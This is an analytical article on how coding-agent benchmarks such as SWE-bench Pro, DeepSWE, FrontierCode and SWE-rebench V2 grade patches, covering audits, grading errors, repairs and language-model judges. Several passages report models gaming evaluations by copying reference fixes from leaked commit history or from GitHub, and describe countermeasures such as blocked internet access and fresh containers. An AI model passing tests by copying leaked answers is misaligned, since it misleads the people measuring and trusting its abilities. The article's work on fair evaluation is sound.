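One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. Its import program looked up missing details on Amazon, and the problem statement is a request to add Google Books as a second source. A programmer could organise the code in many ways and give the new function any name, so the requirements specify the name `stage_from_google_books` and the file it belongs in. They also specify that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one result. Specifying the function name in the same way would have made SWE-bench Verified's `get_annotation` task fair.

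Deng and colleagues tested how much the added text matters by running two models with the full description and then with the problem statement alone. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests wrongly rejecting solutions, because models write more varied solutions without the added text and the tests accept only a narrow range of them.

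If that explanation accounted for the whole drop, GPT-5 would solve 25.9% of the tasks with or without the added text, and the tests would reject about two-thirds of its correct patches when the text is missing. The true share of correct patches rejected must be lower, because the text also makes the work easier. The Open Library requirements, for example, specify which files to change and when to fall back on Google, which the model would otherwise have to work out. Someone could separate the two effects by having engineers judge the patches written without the text, or by giving models only the names. The experiment removed the requirements and the interface together, so it also can't show which helps more.

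*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the requirements for going too far. The author used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the requirements often describe details of the reference fix that no test checks. Including these details turns a programming problem into a set of instructions to follow, without making grading fairer.

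The most common fault in that audit was weak tests. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still required one would pass. Scale AI's review of the tests was unlikely to fix this, because reviewers could only remove tests, and removing one for being too broad meant the remaining tests checked even less.

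### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. In July it withdrew the recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

An automated filter checked each task's description and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, agents built on its coding tool Codex examined each task several times. They could run the tests and look through the repository, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set).

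In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference fix before seeing the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

Both reviews used the four types of flaw introduced earlier: overly strict tests, underspecified descriptions, misleading descriptions and low-coverage tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) gives an example of a misleading description, also from Open Library. The description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail.

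The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Engineers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agents found such tests in 4.1%, about 30. The agents may have overlooked weak tests, or the engineers may have expected more of a test suite. Both figures are probably too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. The LessWrong audit, which drew its tasks at random, found weak tests more often than any other fault, although it depended on one model's reading.

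Scale AI's human reviewers had missed most of these problems. The 2026 conference version of *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a professional engineer reviewing every task, removing ambiguous tests and confirming that the task was solvable. Writing the requirements could also introduce errors, because a person had to notice every detail the tests enforced and state it correctly.

### How models reached 80%

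Models can pass some of the tasks that the engineers called broken. OpenAI reports that the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the highest possible score would be about 70% if nobody could pass a broken task. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if the model passed all 482 tasks that the engineers did not call broken, it must also have passed at least 105 of the 249 they called broken.

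Part of the rise came from changes in how people ran the benchmark. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score under a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. In Deng and colleagues' main results, which had no $2 limit, a high-effort version of GPT-5 scored 41.8% instead of 25.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% instead of 17.6%. Scores also depend on the scaffold. The wiki page *SWE-bench Pro* on systems-analysis.ru lists a best score of roughly 59% on Scale AI's standard setup in mid-2026, while developers using their own scaffolds reported 70% to 80%. Even if every broken task were impossible, a score of 59% would be compatible with the audit, and only the developers' own results would conflict with it.

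Weak tests explain some of this, because the 69 tasks that the engineers faulted mainly for low coverage are easier to pass than they should be and so don't limit the score. Another 180 tasks have other faults, and a model with 587 passes must have passed at least 36 of them.

The audit may have missed many wrong acceptances. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. Its system uses a language model to break the task description into separate requirements and write tests for any that a patch may have missed. It keeps a test only if the reference fix passes it. A second model then removes tests of behaviour that the description does not require, which guards against testing incidental details, a problem for SWE-ABS and PatchDiff. The system found that 34.4% of the passing attempts violated a requirement.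 That figure combines all five benchmarks, so the rate for SWE-bench Pro alone may be higher or lower.

Models can also pass some unfair tests, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The best evidence for SWE-bench Pro comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* by Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), who repaired the public set for Scale AI. Among 27 tasks whose descriptions they had corrected, nine had been passed by at least one agent before the repair, and the other 18 by none.

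The environments for some SWE-bench Pro tasks contained the project's later history, including the fix, as had happened earlier with SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions from this history. In mid-June 2026 the firm replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, which has also measured SWE-bench Pro's grading errors. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests, and after the switch it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8 in the ranking.

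Models with internet access could also find the fix on GitHub. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the reference fix word for word in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes are worth almost 16 points on the public set. Dan and colleagues also cite another repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Models may have memorised other fixes in training, but nobody has measured how many.

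Finally, some of the audit's verdicts may be wrong. The engineers judged 87% of the tasks they reviewed to be broken, but they reviewed only tasks that the filter had already flagged. OpenAI did not mix in tasks known to be sound, so the audit doesn't show how often the engineers object to a fair task. Dan and colleagues had engineers check flags raised by language models, and those engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks.

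The audit shows that many of the flagged tasks have serious faults, but not how much each explanation contributes to the 80.3%. Finding that out would require knowing which broken tasks the model passed and examining how it passed them. No engineer reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so we don't know how many of those are broken. If the engineers' verdicts are right, at least 34.1% of all the tasks are broken.

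### Version 2

According to the GitHub page for *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI had already removed some outdated tests in February 2026, including ones that worked only in 2025. It responded more fully to the audits in October, when Dan and colleagues released a second version of the public set with 642 tasks. They had repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks, discarded 89 and left the other 251 unchanged apart from improvements to the shared grading program.

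Dan and colleagues began with an automated audit that flagged 387 tasks, more than half of the set, and engineers revised those. They then ran two more audits to find remaining faults. In one, a language model compared each task's description with its tests and reference fix, without running anything, and a person reviewed the results. This flagged 161 tasks. In the other, they ran four combinations of model and scaffold on every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had missed.

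One such fault was in a task from vuls, a program that scans computers for security problems. The task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents followed the description and reported the name of its folder, "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference fix removes the ".app" ending, a step the description left out. No agent had ever passed this task. Once the description mentioned the ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared on it passed.

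Over 404 hours, 23 contracted engineers checked every flag on the 200 tasks. Their fixed rule was that the description must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix implements it. They never loosened a test to match a description. If the fault lay in the tests, they discarded the task. This removed 33 tasks with weak tests, including one from the program flipt whose tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. The methods behind SWE-ABS and PROBE might have saved some of these tasks by adding tests.

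To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new description. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Unlike the usual admission check, this one requires a correct patch from someone who doesn't know the expected answer. One such patch can't prove that the tests accept every correct solution, but it would expose most names and messages that the description still omits.

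The table shows the main fault that Dan and colleagues recorded for each task they repaired or discarded.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description omits | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

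Together these are 480 tasks, or 66% of the public set, but not all of them were necessarily broken. Nearly half had changes only to their grading files, such as running one group of tests instead of the whole suite. The first three rows correspond roughly to OpenAI's four types of flaw and add up to 190 tasks, or 26%. That is close to the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents found, although nobody has compared the two lists task by task. Most of the 119 repairs in the first row came from a final review that added missing details as a precaution, so correct solutions to some of those tasks may never have been rejected.

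The faults in the grading program had also caused it to reject correct patches. In another flipt task, every correct patch has to update an example settings file, and the hidden tests come with changes to the same file. The old program could not apply the tests' changes on top of the patch's, so it failed the patch without testing it. Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 attempts to problems of this kind. The new program restores such files before it adds the tests.

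Dan and colleagues also made it harder to pass without solving the task. They removed the later commit history from the environments and cut off the agent's internet access, except for its connection to the model. The original grading program tested each patch in the environment where the agent had worked, so changes outside the patch could affect the result. The new one tests the patch in a fresh copy of the environment.

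They state that they changed no reference fix and edited only one test file, but an outside comparison contradicts this. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), which built its own tasks from both versions, compared 71 tasks that appear in each. For 68 of them, the old reference fix gets the same result on the old and new tests. In the other three, all from flipt, version 2 has a rewritten reference fix and additional tests that the old fix fails. Three tasks hardly affect a score, but results from the two versions are not based on entirely the same tests.

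The engineers spent an average of about two hours on each flagged task. If audits flagged the same share of the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2, checking the flags at that rate would take nearly 18,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company could pay for that, but most research groups could not. The audits by language models and the repairs to the grading program would be much easier to extend to a training set.

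On version 2, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the tasks, failing only four. GPT-6 Astra passes 96.9%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, passes 87.2%. At least one system passes each task, and Dan and colleagues take this as confirmation that every task is solvable. The result is good evidence that the tests no longer require anything impossible, but it can't show that they catch wrong patches, because a wrong patch can pass a weak test. The engineers added almost no tests, and the audit relied on reading to find weak ones, a method that had missed many in SWE-bench Verified.

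These models could also have memorised the fixes, which were public before training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet stops a model from looking up an answer but not from remembering it.

Systems pass so many of the tasks that the full set can't rank the best of them. Dan and colleagues therefore selected 51 hard tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but they still don't separate the top four systems. Selecting tasks this way also tends, by itself, to widen the gaps between strong and weak systems.

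## Tasks written from scratch: DeepSWE and FrontierCode

Scale AI's repairs made SWE-bench Pro fairer, but the solutions to its public tasks were already on GitHub, so models could have trained on them. In 2026 two companies had programmers write tasks and graders for new benchmarks. Datacurve, which sells data for training coding models, released DeepSWE on 26 May. Two weeks later Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, which grades both whether a patch works and whether the project's maintainers would merge it.

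### How DeepSWE grades behaviour

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* has 113 tasks in five programming languages. It is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that Together AI introduced in 2025. The tasks come from 91 active open-source projects, most of which supply only one. As Epoch AI notes, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted its solutions to the projects, so at release no published fix existed for a model to remember.

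One task listed in Datacurve's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* is to extend etree, an XML library. The new code has to compare two files, turn the differences into a patch, apply or reverse that patch, and merge two edited versions of the same original.

In the conference talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, said that the task writers are often maintainers or core contributors of the projects, and that they compete with one another on an online platform. Their prompts average about 2,200 characters, half the length of those in SWE-bench Pro, while the reference solutions average 668 lines, about five times as many as in SWE-bench Pro. The writers state the goal and leave the design open.

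The graders therefore have to accept many designs. The notes published with the talk give the example of `runHook`, a function that runs code supplied by the user. One test gives it ordinary code and checks that the code ran. Another gives it code that takes 10 milliseconds to finish and checks that `runHook` waits for it. The programmer can divide the work among internal functions and name those functions however they like.

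Both tests are needed because a grader with only the first would accept a patch that supports ordinary hooks but not the ones that take time. Datacurve found that Claude models made this kind of mistake, leaving out part of a multi-part request, in about two-thirds of the attempts it examined.

Tests of behaviour can still reject valid solutions. A test has to call `runHook` by its name, so the prompt must give that name or the project must already contain the function. Shi also acknowledged that some prompts still hint at a method. Because the graders check only behaviour, working code passes even if it is badly organised or hard to maintain.

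### Datacurve's comparison with SWE-bench Pro

Datacurve compared how often its graders and those of SWE-bench Pro make mistakes. It took 30 tasks from each benchmark and ran ten agent configurations on every task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then gave a second verdict on each patch. Where the model disagreed with the tests, Datacurve counted the tests as wrong.

| Benchmark | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Total disagreement |
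|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% | 32% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The two kinds of error add up to the total disagreement, apart from rounding, so they appear to be shares of all attempts. The score formula instead uses the share of correct patches rejected and the share of wrong patches accepted, which must be higher. For example, if half of the SWE-bench Pro patches were correct, its tests would have rejected 48% of the correct patches and accepted 17% of the wrong ones. Whatever share was correct, these rates can't be below about 26% and 11%.

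The 900 attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 30 tasks and grading errors cluster by task. Eight tasks with overly strict tests could account for all of the roughly 216 wrong rejections on SWE-bench Pro. If eight of the 30 sampled tasks were flawed, the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth to nearly half. On DeepSWE, a single flawed task could account for all 13 or so disagreements, and the true share could then plausibly be up to 17%.

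The judge's low disagreement with the graders on DeepSWE suggests that it was seldom wrong there. If it had been wrong about a random 5% of the patches, it would have disagreed with even perfect graders about 5% of the time. However, low disagreement would not reveal mistakes that the judge and graders shared, and an ambiguous prompt could mislead both.

The judge may have been less reliable on SWE-bench Pro, whose long task descriptions contain exact requirements. If the judge overlooked one of them, it would approve a patch that the tests had correctly rejected, and Datacurve would have counted the rejection as wrong. As the notes to Shi's talk point out, Datacurve's technical report describes its result as disagreement between the graders and the judge, which is different from a true error rate.

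Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It presents DeepSWE as part of an effort to show that its training data is good, and Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro, sells training data too. The result for SWE-bench Pro is still believable, because OpenAI separately judged about 30% of that benchmark's tasks broken. The low error rates on DeepSWE have less outside support.

### The reference solutions that failed

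Five days after the release, *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) reported a basic check of the graders. Kim ran each of the 113 reference solutions through its own grader, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. All 113 failed at first because the rented computer lacked a Docker component that the grading program needed. After Kim installed it, 109 solutions passed and four failed. Those four failed again when Kim ran them one at a time.

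The cause was unknown. The tasks could be broken, their tests could give random results, or some of the software they depend on could have changed since Datacurve built the environments. If the graders for these four tasks also rejected every other correct solution, 3.5% of the benchmark would be impossible to pass. A random sample of 30 tasks would contain one of the four on average, so Datacurve's comparison could easily have missed the problem.

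Running the standard admission check for SWE-bench tasks on the published environments would have caught these failures, whatever their cause. The check is at least as necessary for tests written from scratch as for tests taken from a merged pull request, since the project's developers have usually run those already.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), released in June, fixed problems with changed dependencies and removed tests that gave random results. Either fix could have resolved Kim's four failures. It also grades each patch in a fresh container, as SWE-bench Pro's second version later did. The test report lists every required test by name, so a test the agent deleted or skipped counts as a failure.

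Datacurve also removed later commits from the project history. It searched the original projects for code similar to the tasks' solutions and found none as of 5 June, so even in the first version, agents could not have copied an answer from the history.

The changes made little difference to most results. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting fell from 70% to 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 58% to 59%. But Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, which moved it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. That gain of about ten tasks is larger than its usual variation between runs, so faults in the old setup may have caused some of its earlier failures.

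Claude Fable 5 led the June results with 70%. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone gives that score a sampling error of about 4 points, and the lead over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 is the better model. In November, Anthropic reported 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 using its own setup, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. By then, DeepSWE's hidden tests and reference solutions had been public for more than five months, so newer models could have trained on them.

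### What maintainers think of passing patches

A project may refuse a patch even if it behaves correctly. To find out how often this happens, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had four maintainers review patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told who or what had written each patch.

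The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. METR took this as a measure of how much such decisions vary and adjusted for it by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to merge. The models' automatic test scores were on average 24 points higher than their adjusted merge rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates.

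The tests had wrongly accepted some patches that did not fix the issue or broke other code. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers objected to code quality considerably more often in GPT-5's patches than in those from the Claude models. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches had only quality problems where the earlier model's would have failed the tests.

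Human contributors can usually revise a patch after a review, but the models had only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks have unfair tests. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and a maintainer may turn down a patch for its style even when the tests were wrong to fail it.

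### How FrontierCode grades a patch

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's work as a reason to grade code quality directly. Cognition recruited more than 20 developers who maintain 36 well-known open-source projects and had them write 150 tasks with detailed grading criteria. Unlike DeepSWE's tasks, some of these are not entirely new, because the maintainers drew them from series of related pull requests, and solutions may exist online. Cognition keeps the tasks private and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, scores a run zero if it finds that the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

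Some of a task's criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to accept it. The rest concern qualities such as readability. A patch passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is then the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it earns 95% of the total weight.

Ordinary tests and commands check that the patch works, breaks nothing else and follows the project's formatting rules. A language model judges matters such as whether the code fits the project's style. Cognition also developed three less common checks.

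*Reverse-classical* grading runs the tests the agent wrote on the original code, where they should fail. This is half of the usual admission check, applied to the agent's tests. It catches tests that would pass whether or not the bug was fixed. A test that always fails would also meet this condition, so the agent's tests must also pass on the new code.

*Scope* checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model checks finer limits, such as keeping the changes within one function.

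*Adaptive* grading has a language model adjust overly strict tests to fit the patch. If a patch names a function `read_type_hint` and the tests call it `get_annotation`, the model can change the name in the tests and then run them as usual. Many correct patches that failed on SWE-bench Verified would have passed with this method. But the model could also change a test so that it misses a real error, such as a function that returns its results in the wrong order.

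Cognition's procedure for checking the graders resembles a manual version of SWE-ABS. Each task's author pretends to be a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution, and Devin looks for further loopholes. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference fix, to see whether the grader is too strict, and four solutions of different quality, to check that their scores fall in the right order across the range from 0 to 100%.

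An experienced developer and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Researchers also write their own solutions to a random selection of tasks, much as second engineers did for the SWE-bench Pro repairs.

Lu, Pan and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, but in one place they apply the figure to wrong acceptances alone and in another to wrong acceptances and wrong rejections combined. Applied to Datacurve's results for SWE-bench Pro, an 81% reduction would leave 1.6% of attempts wrongly accepted under the first reading and 6% wrongly graded under the second. The comparison also depends on what counts as a correct patch, which FrontierCode defines more narrowly than other benchmarks.

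### When working code scores zero

A task from a C++ program for checking JSON files shows how narrow the definition can be. The program prints warnings in many places, and the task is to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for all of them. The function should add the word "warning" and always print to standard error, the output channel for error messages.

The maintainer's criteria require the patch to send every line of a multi-line warning through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go there and the rest will still go to standard error. The criterion is a blocker, so Claude's patch scores zero.

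This is probably a wrong rejection by Zhang and colleagues' definition of a correct patch, because the program does what the task describes. But the maintainer has a good reason to object, and a careful programmer could have foreseen the objection from the request to gather all warnings in one place. In practice the maintainer would probably ask for a small correction, but FrontierCode allows no second attempt. A low score can therefore reflect many patches that need only a little more work.

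At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three versions of the benchmark, scoring 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. One day later, Cognition's Scott Wu announced that Claude Fable 5 had scored 29.3% on the 50 hardest.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects, including security fixes and speed improvements. Its reference solutions change, on average, 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The criteria also require more thorough work.

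| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

A patch that fails any blocker scores zero and no patch scores more than 100%, so the share of a model's patches that pass every blocker is at least as high as its average score. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore passed every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

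Version 2.0 separates the models much better, with scores spanning almost 22 points, compared with at most 8 points on version 1.1. Cognition published the results even though its own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to last. A company that trains models and owns a private benchmark could tune its models to that benchmark, and we would then expect their scores to drop on new tasks. But Gemini and Muse Wonder also lost over 20 points, so the harder tasks may explain most of SWE-2's drop.

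### How reliable a maintainer's judgement is

Maintainers sometimes merge patches that don't do what they are supposed to. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine made no significant improvement or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code. FrontierCode's reverse-classical check would have caught those tests.

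*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used SonarQube, a program that looks for defects and poor style, to check 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. Agents introduced more problems mainly when they changed more code. Most of the problems concerned style and design, while outright bugs were rarer but often severe. The study concludes that a merge isn't reliable evidence of good code.

Those were routine decisions, and projects merge some agents' patches with almost no human review. FrontierCode's maintainers spent days deciding what to require, and other people questioned their choices. Written criteria also apply equally to every patch, while a reviewer may be stricter on some days than others.

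They can't remove differences of opinion between maintainers, though. METR's reviewers rejected about 15 of 47 fixes that their own projects had accepted, so a colleague might well choose different blockers from the author's. A second maintainer of each project could review a sample of patches without seeing the criteria, which would show how much of a FrontierCode score depends on one person's preferences.

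This approach also takes a lot of work. Lu, Pan and colleagues report that the maintainer spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the first 150. The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro spent about two hours on each flagged task. At 40 hours each, writing as many tasks as SWE-rebench V2 contains would take about 1.3 million hours, or more than 700 years of full-time work for one person. Kim ran every reference solution through its grader for less than a cent per task.

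## SWE-rebench V2: language-model judges screening tasks for training

SWE-rebench V2 is a collection of training tasks that Badertdinov and colleagues at Nebius published in 2026 as a successor to the Python-only SWE-rebench. Programs collect, install and test the tasks, and language models judge whether the problem statements are clear. Nobody reads the individual tasks, which puts the collection at the opposite extreme from FrontierCode. Model developers already train on the collection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists it among the sources of a model's training tasks, though Beam's developers also ran their own checks of statements and tests.

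### From 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 tasks

The pipeline starts with GitHub Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub, and narrows down its pull requests step by step.

| Requirement | Pull requests left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 71% |
| Is linked to an issue | 805,598 | 91% |
| Comes from a sufficiently active project | 583,809 | 28% |
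| Installs, and has a fail-to-pass test and stable results | 41,349 | 93% |
| Has a clear problem statement and no sensitive information | 32,079 | 22% |

For common languages such as Python and Java, a project counts as active if it has at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues. This rule drops about four in five projects but only about one in five tasks. For rarer languages, 10 stars and one closed issue are enough. In the final collection, 22% of the tasks are in Python and 21% in Go, and the median reference fix changes 34 lines in three files.

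The largest loss of candidate tasks comes from installing the projects and running their tests. To save effort, SWE-rebench V2 works out the installation once per project instead of once per task. An agent running the model Qwen3-Coder-480B opens the project as it stood at its most recent task, reads the documentation, tries commands, and records the ones that work. The project's other tasks reuse those commands. The agent gets one attempt per project, and only 4,006 of the 21,692 projects yielded any working task.

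Failed installations explain only part of the loss. The projects averaged 27 candidates each, so 4,006 typical projects would have had about 108,000, but only 41,349 remained. The others either failed the later checks or were too old for a recipe written for newer code.

Giving the agent more attempts would save many projects. Badertdinov and colleagues tried it on 103 projects that already had working instructions written by people. The agent exactly matched the results of those instructions for about a quarter of the projects on the first attempt and about 60% within ten. A fixed sequence of prompts, closer to the first SWE-rebench's method, matched only 12% on the first attempt and 16% within ten.

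One installation attempt cost about nine cents in model fees, or roughly $1,900 for all the projects. Running the tests took far more resources. It required 583,809 container builds, 26.36 TiB of storage and about 26,400 hours of computing jobs, or about 50 minutes for every task in the final collection.

### What running the code establishes

The pipeline runs each project's whole test suite with the new tests added, first without the reference fix and then with it. It keeps a candidate if at least one test fails without the fix and passes with it. It then repeats the procedure three times and drops the candidate if any result changes. In compiled languages such as C++, the recipe must rebuild the program after applying the fix, or the tests would run the old version.

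None of this requires judging the task, but it all depends on another program, also written by a model, that reads the test output and records which tests passed. Three reruns can't expose a mistake that this program makes every time. In the published data from Badertdinov and colleagues, a task from the web-crawling library crawler-commons has two fail-to-pass tests, one of which is named "---NO TEST NAME FOUND YET---". The program evidently recorded its own placeholder as a test. In a task from Shadow, a tool for packaging Java programs, the names of some fail-to-pass tests include what looks like a memory address. If a later run produces a different address, a grader that matches tests by name could fail a correct patch.

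Others have since rerun the tasks on their own machines. Prime Intellect, a company that provides training infrastructure, kept only 6,275 of the 32,079 tasks in the cleaned version it describes in *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post. It dropped tasks whose reference fix did not pass reliably, as well as whole languages in which the environments were broken, so many of the discarded tasks may be sound. In *Arctic-SWE*, a study of reinforcement learning for coding agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran 6,584 of the tasks and confirmed 5,308 (81%). Another 959 failed the check, and 317 gave no reliable result.

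### How the judges rate problem statements

Three language models, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, judge the problem statement of each task that runs. Their prompt reuses the question about problem statements from OpenAI's 2024 annotation form, with the same 0-to-3 scale and an example issue for each score. The judges also receive the reference fix and the tests. According to the paper, a task stays in the collection only if all three judges rate its statement adequate.

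Badertdinov and colleagues chose the prompt by comparing a judge's verdicts with OpenAI's human labels for 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They counted a statement as underspecified if any of its three annotators gave it a 2 or 3. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that agree with the human label, and recall is the share of human-flagged statements that the judge flags.

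| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SWE-rebench | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| SPICE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI's rubric | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| OpenAI's rubric with extra advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI's rubric with the reference fix and tests (chosen) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

These definitions assume that a "positive" is an underspecified statement, and the reported accuracy of about 65% confirms this. OpenAI's annotators flagged 651 statements (38.3%) as underspecified. If those are the positives, the judge with the chosen prompt correctly flags 65 of them, misses 586 and wrongly flags about 13 clear statements, which gives the reported accuracy. If the 1,048 clear statements were the positives, the recall of 0.10 would mean that the judge approved only a tenth of them, and the same precision and recall would give an accuracy of only 43%.

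So the judge misses nine in ten of the statements that humans flagged. Its accuracy is hardly better than the 62% it would get by calling every statement clear. Using it to screen SWE-bench would reduce the share of underspecified statements only from 38% to 36%.

Showing the judge the reference fix and tests lowered its recall from 0.24 to 0.10. Seeing the solution may make the problem look clearer than it is, as it may have done for OpenAI's annotators. The effect may depend on the model and on what it is asked to judge. Aggarwal and Hu, whose judges rate tests rather than problem statements, found no measurable change in accuracy when they added the reference fix. Adding it changed 5 of 138 verdicts, while rerunning the same prompt changed 6.

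The human labels are also hard for a judge to match. All three annotators flagged only 61 of the 651 statements, so a judge that flagged exactly those 61 would have a recall of 0.09. Badertdinov and colleagues don't report whether their judge mostly catches these clear-cut cases. The judge in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* instead learns from past human annotations.

Badertdinov and colleagues chose this prompt because they considered precision especially important for filtering. High precision means that few of the discarded tasks are sound. OpenAI accepted the loss of many sound tasks in 2024, when it had only 1,699 to choose from. The Nebius team had 41,349 and could have collected more by giving the installation agent a second attempt, so it could have tolerated losing more sound tasks to a stricter filter.

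### Which rule the filter applied

SWE-rebench V2 also tested ways of combining the three judges. With the older prompt from the first SWE-rebench, gpt-oss-120b alone had a recall of 0.22, and averaging the three judges' scores raised it to 0.31. Another method, "consensus", had a precision of 0.88 but a recall of only 0.06.

That result doesn't fit the rule in the paper. If all three judges must approve a task, a single flag removes it, as in OpenAI's screening. Adding judges can then only catch more underspecified statements, so recall should be at least the 0.22 that gpt-oss-120b achieves alone. A recall of 0.06 makes sense if "consensus" means the opposite rule, where a statement counted as underspecified only if all three judges flagged it.

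The number of tasks removed suggests that the real filter was stricter than the "consensus" method. On SWE-bench, that method would have removed about 2.6% of tasks, but the last step of the pipeline removed 22%. Some of the removed tasks, though probably not most, contained sensitive information.

Even the rule described in the paper doesn't easily explain the 22%. With the chosen prompt, gpt-oss-120b flags 4.6% of SWE-bench statements. If the other two judges flagged as many, and no two judges flagged the same statement, the three together would remove 14%. The other judges may be stricter, or issues from less prominent projects may be less clear.

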